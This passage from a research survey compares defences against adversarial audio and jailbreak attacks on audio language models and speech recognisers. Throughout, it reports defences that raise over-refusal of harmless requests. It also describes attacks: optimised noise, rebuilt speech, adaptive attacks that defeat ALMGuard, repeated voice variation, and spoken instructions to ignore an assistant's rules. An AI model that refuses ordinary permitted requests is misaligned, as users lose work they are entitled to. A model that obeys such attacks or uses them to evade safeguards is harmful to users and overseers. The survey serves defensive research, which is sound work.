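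With the longest suffix, 65% of the Rebellion model's answers began with "Sure", twice the share that were harmful. The attack is designed to make the model skip its reasoning and start by agreeing. The model often did start by agreeing, but then wrote out its safety reasoning anyway and refused. Huang and colleagues call this thinking twice. In their example, the model answers a request for a computer virus by offering it, but then considers the safety policy and refuses.

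Huang and colleagues attribute the model's recovery from a bad start to training against the worst-case drift. The objective does not obviously explain this recovery, though, since it contains no term that rewards it. The behaviour may also be easier to defeat than the scores suggest. In these cases, the attack achieved its stated aim but did nothing to prevent the second round of reasoning. An attacker who knew about the behaviour could try to prevent that round too, but Huang and colleagues did not test this.

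The accuracy figures also don't rule out over-refusal. Arithmetic and biology questions rarely sound dangerous, so a model that refused anything that sounded risky could still answer them. Such caution might explain some of the protection against rephrased requests. The evidence comes from one model and two attacks, only one of which involves a sound without words. Huang and colleagues did not test faint perturbations spread across the speech, or attacks that silence a model.

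### Synthetic embeddings in place of audio

Training can also work on a model's internal representations without searching for the worst case. Feng and colleagues name two such methods for audio language models. One reshapes the representations to reduce over-refusal, which *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) calls a critical difficulty for such defences. The other, synthetic embedding augmented safety alignment (SEA), replaces audio recordings with lists of numbers that the model treats as audio.

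Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SEA*, wanted to train models on harmful audio without recording or synthesising any. They started with the encoder's output for a silent recording. Keeping the model unchanged, they adjusted this output along the gradient until the model described the "recording" as containing a chosen harmful activity or product. They then paired the resulting embedding with a written question about "this activity" and a safe answer. For Qwen2-Audio, each embedding took about 12 seconds on one graphics card, and the search succeeded 98.4% of the time.

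The training set had 3,000 examples, a third of them harmless. Lu and colleagues compared SEA with training on the same number of written examples alone. They tried fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce a good answer, and preference training, which teaches it to favour a better answer over a worse one. The table shows attack success rates. In the middle two columns, a voice speaks only the harmful phrase and the question is written.

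| Training of Qwen2-Audio | Whole request spoken | Phrase spoken | White noise, then phrase | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.70% | 24.06% | 34.31% | 20.18% |
| Text, fine-tuning | 4.82% | 21.40% | 16.45% | 11.93% |
| SEA, fine-tuning | 2.24% | 1.73% | 1.77% | 2.26% |
| Text, preferences | 4.85% | 18.87% | 35.56% | 16.40% |
| SEA, preferences | 4.61% | 3.16% | 4.15% | 4.90% |

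(The average includes a fourth test with no audio.) Three seconds of white noise before the phrase made the original model easier to jailbreak, but after fine-tuning with SEA, the noise made almost no difference. The training contained no noise, so SEA gave some protection against an unfamiliar wordless sound. However, the noise was not optimised against the model. The written question also changed slightly to refer to the end of the recording, so the noise may not account for the whole effect in the original model.

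SEA's advantage was greatest when the test resembled its training examples, with the harmful content in the audio and a vague question in writing. When a voice spoke the whole request, preference training with SEA did barely better than preference training on text (4.61% against 4.85%). The model had probably learned, in part, to be careful with requests split between audio and text. Fine-tuning gave the best protection but lowered the model's score on a test of speech understanding from 5.47 to 4.87. Preference training avoided this loss, so Lu and colleagues recommend it.

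SEA's embeddings can't be played as audio, so no listener could hear words in them. They are still almost the opposite of empty sounds, because Lu and colleagues chose them for the harmful content that the model detects in them. The method shows that training material doesn't need to be real audio, but not that it can lack the content the model should learn to refuse.

### Training material without harmful content

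The closest test of that question comes from text models. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) proposes Latent Personality Alignment, which applies latent adversarial training to 66 short statements from personality questionnaires. The statements describe undesirable traits, along the lines of "I insult people" or "I shirk my duties". Perturbations inside the network push the model to agree with each statement, while training teaches it to reply "I do not agree with this statement". The training set contains no dangerous requests or jailbreaks.

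After 30 training steps, which took minutes on one graphics card, plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak almost never succeeded against Qwen3-8B. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic hardly changed. For comparison, Merzouk and colleagues ran ordinary targeted latent adversarial training, which used 4,947 harmful prompts and 165,297 harmless ones. It did slightly better on some attacks against Llama-3-8B.

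Those two models had already gone through extensive safety training, so the statements might only have strengthened refusals learned from harmful examples. Merzouk and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on Mistral-7B, which has much weaker refusals, for eight steps and without adjusting any settings.

| Attack on Mistral-7B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 79% | 33% |
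| Optimised text (GCG) | 78% | 3% |
| Optimised text (AutoPrompt) | 74% | 1% |
| Jailbreak template (AutoDAN) | 81% | 1% |
| Rewording (PAIR) | 73% | 25% |
| Rewording (TAP) | 68% | 17% |

The average reduction of 82% overstates the protection because, after training, direct requests worked more often than any jailbreak. An attacker could make the request directly and succeed a third of the time, though more training might have lowered that rate. The result is still striking for 66 statements about character, but even Mistral-7B had been taught to follow instructions and sometimes refused before the new training. Nobody has shown that the statements would produce refusals in a model that never refused.

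Merzouk and colleagues also checked whether the model had just become more reluctant to answer. On 1,000 harmless prompts that sound toxic, the original Qwen3-8B refused 53%, the model trained on personality statements 66%, and the one trained on harmful prompts 99%. The increase of 13 percentage points is a real drawback, but general reluctance doesn't explain the whole effect. The 99% refusal rate is hard to reconcile with the results of Sheshadri and colleagues, whose Llama-3 model complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues used a different model and their own requests, while Merzouk and colleagues chose a benchmark of prompts that safety-trained models tend to refuse.

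The protection may also have come from the instruction placed before each statement in training, which allowed the model to decline and gave it the words for a refusal. When Merzouk and colleagues removed that instruction and trained again, plain harmful requests succeeded 4% of the time, so the protection did not depend on it.

The content of the statements mattered mainly for keeping the model useful. Merzouk and colleagues tried statements about unrelated traits such as artistic interests, statements with randomly shuffled replies, and a reversed version that taught the model to agree with undesirable statements, such as that it insults people. With enough training, all of these could also reduce attack success, but they severely damaged the model's general abilities, so attack success alone is not enough to judge the method. When each version had reached 5% attack success on plain harmful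 requests, the original scored at least 19% higher on a short knowledge test than any of the others.

These results are for text models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and nobody has repeated them with audio. They suggest that training material does not need to include explicit harm if it is related to the behaviour the trainer wants. Noise and silence are unrelated to refusing a harmful request, so as training material they may be closer to the statements about artistic interests than to the ones about insulting people.

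## Results on attacks that were left out of training

A claim that a defence works on new attacks means little until one knows how new they were. The tests fall roughly on a scale:

1. A new clip from a familiar attack, as in the test by Alexos and colleagues.
2. A larger budget, such as more search steps or a larger permitted change. Jati and colleagues trained with ten attack steps and tested with 100.
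3. A new method that makes the same kind of change, such as a better search for faint noise to add to the waveform.
4. A new kind of change, such as a short burst before the speech when the training used only faint noise spread across it.
5. An adaptive attack, such as noise that someone optimises with the defence in place.

Only an attack that uses a new kind of change is clearly unseen. An attack with a larger budget is formally outside the attack family, because the limit is part of the family's definition, but its sounds are still familiar. Adaptive attacks come last because they are usually the hardest to resist. They differ in what the attacker knows, and may succeed with exactly the kind of change that appeared in training.

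Few experiments have tested adversarial training proper beyond the middle of this scale. Two of them tested speech recognisers. A third, Rebellion, trained a model that gave harmful answers to between 1.25% and 32.5% of requests followed by optimised noise, depending on the length of the noise, but did not measure over-refusal. The other results below come from defences that learn from a fixed collection of attacks or harmful requests, without searching for the current model's worst case. These results can show whether learning from some attacks helps against others, but not whether the worst-case search adds anything.

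### Adversarially trained recognisers

Liao and colleagues tested a new attack on their four versions of Whisper small, which had been adversarially trained to withstand noise added to the waveform. The new attack rebuilds the whole recording as speech with slightly different acoustic features, rather than adding separate noise. Listeners can still easily follow the rebuilt recordings, which volunteers transcribed with an error rate of 5.47%.

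The table gives word error rates on English audiobooks. It assumes that the training used PGD or something close to it, as is usual.

| Attack | What is new | Original Whisper | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.8% | 5.7–5.9% |
| PGD | Clips | 61.1% | 8.1–9.8% |
| PGD with momentum | Method | 77.7% | 16.2–17.0% |
| Attack designed to transfer between models | Method | 78.8% | 30.3–39.1% |
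| Rebuilt speech | Kind of change | 75.4% | 67.2–71.3% |

Adversarial training lowered the error rate by more than 50 percentage points under PGD but by only 4 to 8 points on the rebuilt speech. On rebuilt Chinese speech, the character error rate was 72.3% before training and about 66% after. Rebuilding the speech does not by itself cause these high error rates. When the researchers switched off the part that pushes the transcript towards errors, the rate on English fell to 6.6%.

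The comparison is not quite even, because the attacks have no common measure of size. Liao and colleagues tuned each attack to be as strong as possible while keeping automatic ratings of speech quality above a threshold, so the rebuilt speech may differ from the original waveform by much more than PGD's noise does. However, an attacker has no reason to stay within the limit used in training. Liao and colleagues also prepared every attack on the original Whisper, and someone with access to the trained versions could probably make stronger attacks.

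The muting segment in the same experiment also counts as a new kind of change, but it probably just no longer matched the model's weights after retraining.

Nafez and colleagues kept the same kind of change but gave the attacker more information. Their adaptive attacker works from a defended copy of the public model and never sees or queries the private one. The table shows their word error rates, averaged over two languages (Polish and Portuguese) and three recognisers.

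| Training | Clean speech | Attack made on the public model | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations from the public model only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| The same plus standard adversarial training | 16.5% | 28.9% | 45.2% |
| Full method | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

The training method that worked best against the simple attack worked worst against the adaptive one. Even the full method, which Nafez and colleagues designed with the adaptive attack in mind, had nearly twice as much error under that attack as under the simple one. For a recogniser, the closest equivalent to over-refusal is error on clean speech. Across all the languages and recognisers in the study, standard adversarial training raised clean-speech error from 16.4% to 20.3%, and error under the simple attack was 42.8%. The full method raised clean-speech error to 18.9%, and error under the simple attack was 27.8%.

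### A guard trained on mixtures of sounds

For audio language models, the lowest attack success rates on unfamiliar attacks come from a guard, which is a separate model that checks each request before the assistant answers it. *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 8,545 harmful examples, which it learns to refuse, and 1,828 harmless ones. In most of the harmful examples, harmful speech overlaps with harmless speech. In others, sounds of violence or sex play behind harmless speech, or two speakers discuss something dangerous and an innocuous written question refers to their conversation.

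They then tested the guard on two attacks from another benchmark. Speech insertion delivers part of a harmful request as speech, and speech editing alters a spoken request, for example by changing its speed or adding noise. The table shows attack success rates, with false alarms on harmless recordings in the last column.

| Model | Speech insertion | Speech editing | Mixtures like those in training | False alarms |
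|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 23.17% | 33.00% | 92.83% | 1.25% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 8.94% | 12.00% | 81.50% | 0.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.41% | 23.00% | 66.75% | 1.00% |
| SALMONN-Guard | 0.00% | 3.00% | 11.32% | 0.00% |

The insertion test used 246 recordings, so the true rate could be as high as about 1.5% even though the result was zero. The editing test used 100 requests with 18 edits each. All four rates in that column are whole percentages, which suggests that the researchers scored requests rather than individual edits. If so, the guard failed on three of 100 requests, and the true rate could be as high as 8.5%. Even these upper limits would be large improvements on the model that the guard started from.

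Yang and colleagues conclude that the guard has learned the underlying principles of malicious audio manipulation. On the scale above, the unfamiliar attacks do make a new kind of change, but the guard may have handled them well because they were easier than the familiar ones. In the table, Qwen2.5-Omni failed on 93% of the mixtures but on only 23% and 33% of the other two sets. A guard trained to find harmful speech under other voices should have little trouble when the same sort of speech is merely faster or noisier.

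Both attacks also leave harmful content in the speech, where the guard can detect it. An attack that adds a faint optimised sound to an innocent question contains no harmful content that a listener could hear. Yang and colleagues did not test this kind of attack or optimise any sound against the guard itself.

The false alarm rate of zero should also be interpreted carefully. It comes from 400 harmless recordings, with questions such as whether a recording is suitable for a young child. A model that always says yes would also have no false alarms. Qwen2-Audio came close to this, with 1.25% false alarms on the harmless recordings and a 100% failure rate on both kinds of overlapping audio. The guard does better because it also rejected most of the harmful mixtures. But the 400 recordings do not test whether it would block harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, which are the usual cause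 of over-refusal.

### Leaving out a whole benchmark

A leave-one-benchmark-out test trains a defence on all attack benchmarks but one and tests it on the one left out. Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, ran such a test on six audio language models. (This is a different team from the one that rebuilt speech to attack Whisper.)

Their defence is based on an analysis of jailbreaks that had worked. At every layer of the model, they measured how well a linear classifier could separate the model's internal representations of these jailbreaks from those of harmless inputs, and how much probability the model assigned to words that begin a refusal. In Qwen2-Audio, the classifier became increasingly accurate in the middle and late layers, while the probability of a refusal stayed near zero. The researchers infer that the information about risk is present but does not lead to a refusal.

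AEGIS tries to connect the two. A small network, the gate, takes the representation at one middle layer and computes a risk score g between 0 and 1. In later layers, small trained matrices A and B then change the representation h:

$$h_l \leftarrow h_l+\alpha\, g\, B_l A_l h_l$$

where l is the layer and α is the strength of the change. Below a threshold for g, nothing happens. Above it, the software raises α step by step until the model starts to refuse. The original model stays frozen. Training teaches the gate to label examples as harmful or harmless and the matrices to produce the right response, with a small penalty on g to discourage needless intervention.

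The three benchmarks were AJailBench, JALMBench and the dialogues from SACRED-Bench, the collection that accompanies SALMONN-Guard. Without a defence, the models gave unsafe answers 17.9% of the time on average. AEGIS reduced this to 0.4% when the tested benchmark was represented in training and to 2.6% when it was left out. The models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous 16.9% of the time on average without AEGIS, 23.2% with the benchmark in training and 23.7% with it left out.

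Results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. The table gives unsafe rates and over-refusal for four of the six models, before AEGIS and after training that excluded the tested benchmark.

| Model | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 7.9% → 0.1% | 16.9% → 7.5% | 17.2% → 0.0% | 10.8% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 12.55% → 0.8% | 16.7% → 0.8% | 42.45% → 0.0% | 36.8% → 42.1% |
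| Ultravox v0.5 | 7.2% → 4.0% | 4.4% → 2.4% | 0.4% → 0.0% | 26.8% → 28.1% |
| Voxtral Small | 18.9% → 10.3% | 22.8% → 13.2% | 26.4% → 0.4% | 3.2% → 12.8% |

On AJailBench and JALMBench, AEGIS removed less than half of the unsafe answers from Voxtral Small and Ultravox. Voxtral alone accounts for about half of the unsafe rate that remained across all six models. When training included examples from these benchmarks, Voxtral's unsafe rate was only 0.6% on each, so the method can work on Voxtral but failed to transfer to attacks left out of training. Voxtral's over-refusal also quadrupled. The researchers call the average increase marginal, but Voxtral's is hard to describe that way.

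A new benchmark does not always test a new kind of attack. SACRED-Bench takes some of its harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard text collection, and Feng and colleagues also list AdvBench among the sources of the other two benchmarks. The same requests may therefore appear in both training and the test, and Liao and colleagues do not mention removing duplicates. Many of the attacks also rely on wording, language or dialogue, so the test measures protection against disguised speech more than protection against sounds without words.

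The gate might also have learned to detect unusual recordings rather than risk. Its harmful training examples were jailbreaks, including dialogues, foreign languages and altered audio, while its harmless ones were ordinary spoken requests. A gate that flagged unusual recordings would do well on all three benchmarks, and the over-refusal test would not reveal this because it also consists of plain spoken requests. Testing AEGIS on harmless dialogues and harmless requests with altered audio would have shown whether it refuses those too.

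The gate does, however, reduce over-refusal. When Liao and colleagues removed it and applied the late-layer changes to every input, Qwen2-Audio remained almost as safe, with unsafe rates of 0.3%, 2.0% and 2.2% on the three benchmarks. But its over-refusal rose by 21.9 percentage points, compared with 5.3 points with the gate. The gate is also an obvious target for attack, because any input it scores as harmless passes through unchanged. The researchers acknowledge that they tried no adaptive attack.

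### RRS and ALMGuard in two sets of tests

Liao and colleagues also retrained several earlier defences on the data they used for AEGIS and compared them on Qwen2-Audio. The first three result columns give unsafe rates.

| Defence | AJailBench | JALMBench | SACRED-Bench | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55% | 16.70% | 42.45% | 36.8% |
| RRS | 11.61% | 26.32% | 38.71% | 48.1% |
| ALMGuard | 13.09% | 22.73% | 43.55% | 48.8% |
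| Defensive prompt | 9.73% | 26.96% | 33.94% | 48.8% |
| Transcription by Whisper first | 12.15% | 31.09% | 3.17% | 38.2% |
| AEGIS, tested benchmark left out | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.00% | 42.1% |

On JALMBench, RRS and ALMGuard both appear to make the model less safe than it was with no defence, and each adds over 11 points of over-refusal. Yet their own developers report good results, and ALMGuard's developers report success against attacks absent from training.

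RRS comes from Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, the team that had earlier found that silence and noise can weaken refusals. It works on the representation from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. The researchers asked harmful questions with an added instruction to refuse, then measured the average difference from the representations of similar harmless questions. They kept the components of this difference that most raised the score of the word "I", as in "I'm sorry". If Δ is the result and V₀(x) is the original representation of a question x, training moves the model towards

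$$V_0(x)+\Delta\ \text{ for harmful } x,\qquad V_0(x)-\Delta\ \text{ for harmless } x$$

Δ is a single fixed direction, whereas latent adversarial training searches for the most damaging one.

In Yang and colleagues' own tests on Qwen2-Audio, RRS cut the attack success rate from 6.17% to 2.40% for spoken harmful questions and from 28.11% to 5.94% for questions split between audio and text. Over-refusal rose only from 1.31% to 2.06%. But both training and testing used plain harmful questions, so these results belong at the bottom of the scale, with new clips. Yang and colleagues also warn that jailbreaks and adversarial audio may still pose a risk, so the poor results in the AEGIS comparison don't contradict anything they reported.

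The retraining may also have put RRS at a disadvantage. Its original training set pairs each harmful question with a harmless rewrite, so the difference between them reflects harm more than topic. For example, it pairs a question about teaching a dog to attack cats with one about teaching it to befriend them. The AEGIS data instead combined jailbreaks with general harmless requests. In a related fine-tuning experiment by Yang and colleagues, replacing the paired questions with unrelated harmless ones raised Qwen2-Audio's over-refusal from 10.11% to 16.63%.

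The over-refusal figures from the two studies are not comparable. With no defence, the same model refused 1.31% of harmless requests in one study and 36.8% in the other. The AEGIS test uses requests chosen because they sound dangerous, so even a careful model will refuse some of them. A one-point increase on the easier set could correspond to a much larger increase on the harder one.

ALMGuard has a stronger claim to transfer. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, leave the model's weights alone and learn one fixed change to the spectrogram, which they then add to every input. In effect, they use PGD for defence. They search for the change δ that makes a refusal most likely:

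$$\min_{\|m\odot\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{a,x}\Big[L\big(f(M(a(x))+m\odot\delta),\,y_{\text{refuse}}\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a harmful request, a is an attack applied to it, M computes the spectrogram and f is the frozen model. The mask m limits the change to the 48 of 128 frequency bands where it affects refusals most relative to its effect on transcription. The search used 50 requests under three attacks. The table gives attack success rates averaged over four models, with random noise for comparison.

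| Attack | In training | No defence | Random noise | ALMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised noise after the request | Yes | 53.5% | 15.0% | 4.6% |
| Optimised noise over the request | Yes | 68.5% | 22.4% | 7.8% |
| Reworded request | Yes | 39.1% | 35.5% | 26.3% |
| Perturbation from *I am bad* | No | 29.3% | 15.4% | 1.9% |
| Harmful examples before the request | No | 18.3% | 21.2% | 10.9% |
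| Persuasive rewording | No | 41.2% | 42.9% | 36.0% |

ALMGuard's best result on an attack left out of training, a fall from 29.3% to 1.9%, was against another optimised perturbation, so the attack was new more in its method than in the kind of change it made to the audio. ALMGuard helped only a little against persuasive rewording, and barely at all on Qwen2-Audio (47.6% to 46.2%). Its protection therefore depends more on whether an attack works through sound or through words than on whether the attack appeared in training.

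This accounts for most of the apparent conflict with the AEGIS comparison, whose benchmarks contain many attacks that work through words. ALMGuard left the unsafe rate almost unchanged on two of the three benchmarks, which is consistent with its developers' own results on persuasive rewording. The rise in the unsafe rate on JALMBench is harder to explain, but a defensive prompt and a plain transcription step raised it even more. Perhaps Qwen2-Audio misinterprets many of these recordings, and any change to how it processes them leads to more relevant answers, including more harmful ones. This explanation is untested, but it would mean that the increase is not specific to RRS or ALMGuard.

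Jin and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. They report that on Qwen2-Audio the word error rate rose from 6.85% to 8.70% and a ten-point rating of answer quality fell from 6.25 to 5.69. They call both changes negligible, but the second is larger than that. A model that refused more harmless requests would probably lose some points on answer quality, but the rating does not separate refusals from other faults.

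They also offer a theorem in support of transfer. With probability at least 1 − α,

$$R(\delta)\le \hat R(\delta)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

where R̂ is the average loss on n training jailbreaks and R is the expected loss on future ones, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Jin and colleagues take this to cover unseen attacks. But the theorem assumes that the training jailbreaks are random draws from the distribution of future ones, which amounts to assuming that no new kind of attack will appear. It also requires a δ chosen independently of the training jailbreaks, and ALMGuard fits δ to them. Even for new clips the bound is loose. Fifty requests under three attacks give an n of at most 150, and the margin at 95% confidence is then about 0.11.

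ALMGuard did much worse in the adaptive test. On one model, LLaMA-Omni, optimised noise added after the request succeeded 78.1% of the time without a defence and 2.9% with ALMGuard. Jin and colleagues then repeated the search for noise with ALMGuard's fixed change in place, so that the attack could take account of it. This time ALMGuard lowered the success rate by only 11.9%, to 66% or 69%, depending on whether they mean percentage points or a relative reduction. All the other defences in the test did worse, with success rates above 70%. Most of ALMGuard's original protection therefore depended on the attacker not knowing about it.

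### A guard against repeated attempts

An attacker can also vary an ordinary request until one version works. Feng and colleagues tested VoiceSHIELD, a guard much smaller than SALMONN-Guard, this way. Ranjan, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *VoiceSHIELD-Small*, built it by adding a small classifier to the frozen encoder of Whisper small. The classifier receives the encoder's output averaged over time, and they trained only the classifier. Their data were 6,310 English clips that actors recorded in a studio. Most of the malicious clips were attempts to manipulate a voice assistant, such as instructions to ignore its rules or reveal a password.

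On 947 new clips of the same kind, the guard was right 99.16% of the time. It missed seven of 300 malicious clips and wrongly flagged one of 647 safe ones, a false alarm rate of 0.15%. The errors point to limits in the training data. Four of the missed clips had loud background noise, and one used a type of manipulation that was absent from training. The wrongly flagged clip had a non-native accent and two people talking at once.

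Averaging over time may make the guard especially weak against short triggers. Ranjan and colleagues consider it an advantage that averaging reduces the influence of brief sounds, because malicious intent usually extends over a whole utterance. But a 0.64-second muting segment occupies only about 2% of Whisper's 30-second window. The encoder may spread some of the segment's effect to other positions, but averaging still makes it harder for the guard to detect.

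Feng and colleagues placed the guard in front of ten open models and tried 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. In the two kinds of repeated attack, they made 20 versions of each request and counted the attack as successful if any version worked. One kind varied the speaker's language, accent, emotion, age, gender or speaking rate. The other changed the audio's pitch or tempo, compressed it, or added noise, reverberation or silence. The table gives attack success rates, with over-refusal in the last row.

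| Attack | No defence | VoiceSHIELD | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreak instructions read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Fictional framing | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Harmful request among harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Repeated variation of the voice | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Repeated alteration of the audio | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
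| Over-refusal of harmless requests | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

VoiceSHIELD almost completely stopped jailbreak instructions read aloud, which closely resemble its training data, but it had little effect on attacks that repeatedly varied the voice. Repetition magnifies small weaknesses, but it does not explain why the guard had so little effect. If each of the 20 versions had the same independent chance p of success, the overall rate would be 1 − (1 − p)²⁰. Overall rates of 45.8% and 44.1% would then correspond to p values of about 3.0% and 2.9%. Real attempts are not independent or equally likely to succeed, but the calculation suggests that the guard blocked very few of the individual versions that would have worked.

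Unfamiliar voices may be only part of the reason. Even with no variation, the guard let through more than half of the plain harmful requests that would have succeeded without it. Its training had concentrated on attempts to manipulate an assistant, which may be why it missed straightforward requests for dangerous information. Feng and colleagues describe the guard as precise but brittle to acoustic search. Some of that brittleness probably comes from the content of the requests. A test that varied the voice in jailbreak instructions instead of plain requests would separate the two causes.

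The guard wrongly flagged 0.15% of safe studio clips in its original test, but when placed in front of the ten models, it raised over-refusal from 17.1% to 30.7%. The defensive prompt, which involves no training, worked much better than the guard against repeated variation, but its over-refusal rate was even higher.

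## Why training against one attack family leaves gaps, and attempts to widen it

Adversarial training can fail on a new attack for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The training may never have covered the kind of change the attacker makes. The model may have learned to recognise the style of the training attacks instead of the harm in the request. The search for attacks during training may have stopped finding weaknesses that remain, or the model may have memorised the attacked examples. Researchers described most of these faults in image recognition between 2018 and 2020, and recent work on speech and language models has found them again.

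### Protection covers only the set that training searched

Suppose a recording has four readings, x = (1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A model scores it by multiplying each reading by a weight and adding the results, and any positive score counts as correct. Model A has weights (1, 0, 0, 0), so it uses only the first reading and scores 1.5. Model B has weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and also scores 1.5.

One attacker adds a hum, which can change every reading by up to 0.5. Another adds a click, which can change any of the readings by a total of up to 2.

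| Model | Clean score | Worst hum | Worst click |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The hum reduces A's margin by only 0.5, because A ignores three of the four readings. It reduces B's margin by 0.25 for each reading, or 1 in total. The click reduces A's margin by 2, because the attacker can put the whole change on the one reading that A uses. It reduces B's margin by 1, whichever reading it changes. Training against the hum therefore selects A, which has the larger margin under that attack, and A then fails on the click.

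For any model of this kind with weights w, the worst scores are

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot(x+\delta)=w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_1,\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_1\le\tau} w\cdot(x+\delta)=w\cdot x-\tau\|w\|_\infty$$

where ε limits the hum, τ limits the click, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights and ‖w‖∞ is the largest of them. Training against a hum keeps the sum small, and one way to do that is to rely on a single strong reading. Training against a click keeps the largest weight small, which spreads the reliance out. Model B survives both attacks here, so the two aims are not always incompatible. But on the way from B to A, each gain in margin against the hum costs twice as much margin against the click.

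The example simplifies one from *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019), which also proves a stronger result. In the paper's artificial data, each input has one strong feature that usually matches the correct label and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. A tiny change to every feature can reverse the correlation for all the weak ones, while a change concentrated on the strong feature can flip it. No classifier for these data can average less than 50% error over the two attacks, so none can do better than always giving the same answer. Real data are much more complicated, as Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge, so the theorem does not show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

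They found a milder version of it in real photographs. A network trained on faint noise classified 71.0% of images correctly under that noise, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between faint noise and a concentrated change for each image. An ordinary network got none right against this attacker, so the training transferred only a little.

Liao and colleagues found the same gap in speech recognition in 2026. In their experiment, adversarial training on noise helped Whisper far less against rebuilt speech than against noise. A short burst before the speech resembles a click, and faint noise across a whole recording a hum.

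### Learning a mark of the attack

In adversarial training, a model can learn to rely on any feature that separates the attacked examples from the rest. In the adversarial stage used by Alexos and colleagues, every harmful recording was perturbed and every harmless one was clean, so a model could have reduced its loss by refusing whenever it detected a perturbation. Their larger model did not rely on this alone, since it also refused all the clean harmful requests in the test. It might still refuse perturbed harmless questions, but they did not report testing this. Adding similar perturbations to the harmless recordings would remove the shortcut.

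Adversarial training can also teach a model a fixed answer. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, examined a version of the text model Qwen2.5-14B that another team had adversarially trained to give set refusals. Of 100,000 sampled answers to plain harmful requests, 99.66% were identical, while the original model's most common answer made up 0.03%. When the researchers supplied the opening words of a harmful answer, the trained model's direct refusals disappeared within eight tokens. It then mostly produced broken or repetitive text and only occasionally complied. The model had evidently learned to begin with a refusal better than it had learned to return to refusing once a harmful answer was underway.

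Their own method uses a less rigid label. It trains the model under attack to imitate what a copy of itself would write after the same request without the attack, much like the rule suggested earlier for labelling triggers. After this training, at least one of the attacks in the main comparison still worked on 14% of harmful requests for Qwen and 8% for Llama-3-8B, down from 100% for both before it. The requests were new, but the training had used the same kinds of attack, so the result is not evidence that the protection transfers to unseen attacks.

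The method also made the models refuse many more harmless requests. On 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, Qwen's answer rate fell from 84.0% to 31.2%, and Llama's fell from 80.0% to 44.0%. Qwen became especially likely to refuse prompts in which a word such as "kill" had an innocent meaning. Akhondzadeh and colleagues see this as a sign that the model reacts to surface cues, but say the errors alone are not enough to show what it learned. Zolkepli's quietest speech recogniser may have made a similar mistake when it omitted repeated speech as well as noise.

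### When the search fails but the weakness remains

Where the loss is flat, PGD has no slope to follow and stops at a harmless perturbation, even if a damaging one is nearby. Training on these weak perturbations then looks successful. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can develop during training without anyone intending it.

Tramèr and Boneh found a clear case in networks that classify handwritten digits. Most pixels in each image are black, with a value of exactly zero. The networks learned to ignore any value below a threshold, which protected them against faint noise because the noise could not cross it. A change concentrated in a few pixels could cross it easily, but the loss was flat just above zero, so a gradient-based search did not find that change. Even when the training included concentrated changes, the network learned to ignore small values in the same way. It seemed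 to resist gradient-based attacks of that kind, but its accuracy was only 52% against attacks that do not use gradients. Digital silence also consists of exact zeros, so a speech recogniser could in principle learn a similar threshold.

A year earlier, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that an attacker could not use directly. Some contained steps with no useful slope, such as rounding, and others added randomness or chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers bypassed six of the seven completely and the other partly. They found no such fault in multi-step adversarial training, though the results on handwritten digits qualify that finding.

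Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of the problem:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the gradient work better than attacks with it.
- Random search finds successful attacks where gradient search does not.
- Allowing larger changes does not make attacks more successful.
- Attacks with no size limit still fail on some inputs.

Other researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it is not proof, because the list of signs misses some cases.

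The signs of gradient masking are still useful for reading the speech experiments. The attack by Alexos and colleagues had no size limit, so if its success rate levelled off well below 100% on a model, either the model's gradients were masked or the attack had a poor target. Rebellion, the audio defence that perturbs internal representations, looks better here because attacks on it succeeded more often as the noise got longer. An attack without gradients would be a stronger check on both. Such a check matters even more for models that turn sound into discrete tokens. Choosing the nearest entry in a codebook is a kind of rounding, which can mask gradients, so a failed gradient attack is weak evidence that such a model is safe.

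### Overfitting to the attacked examples

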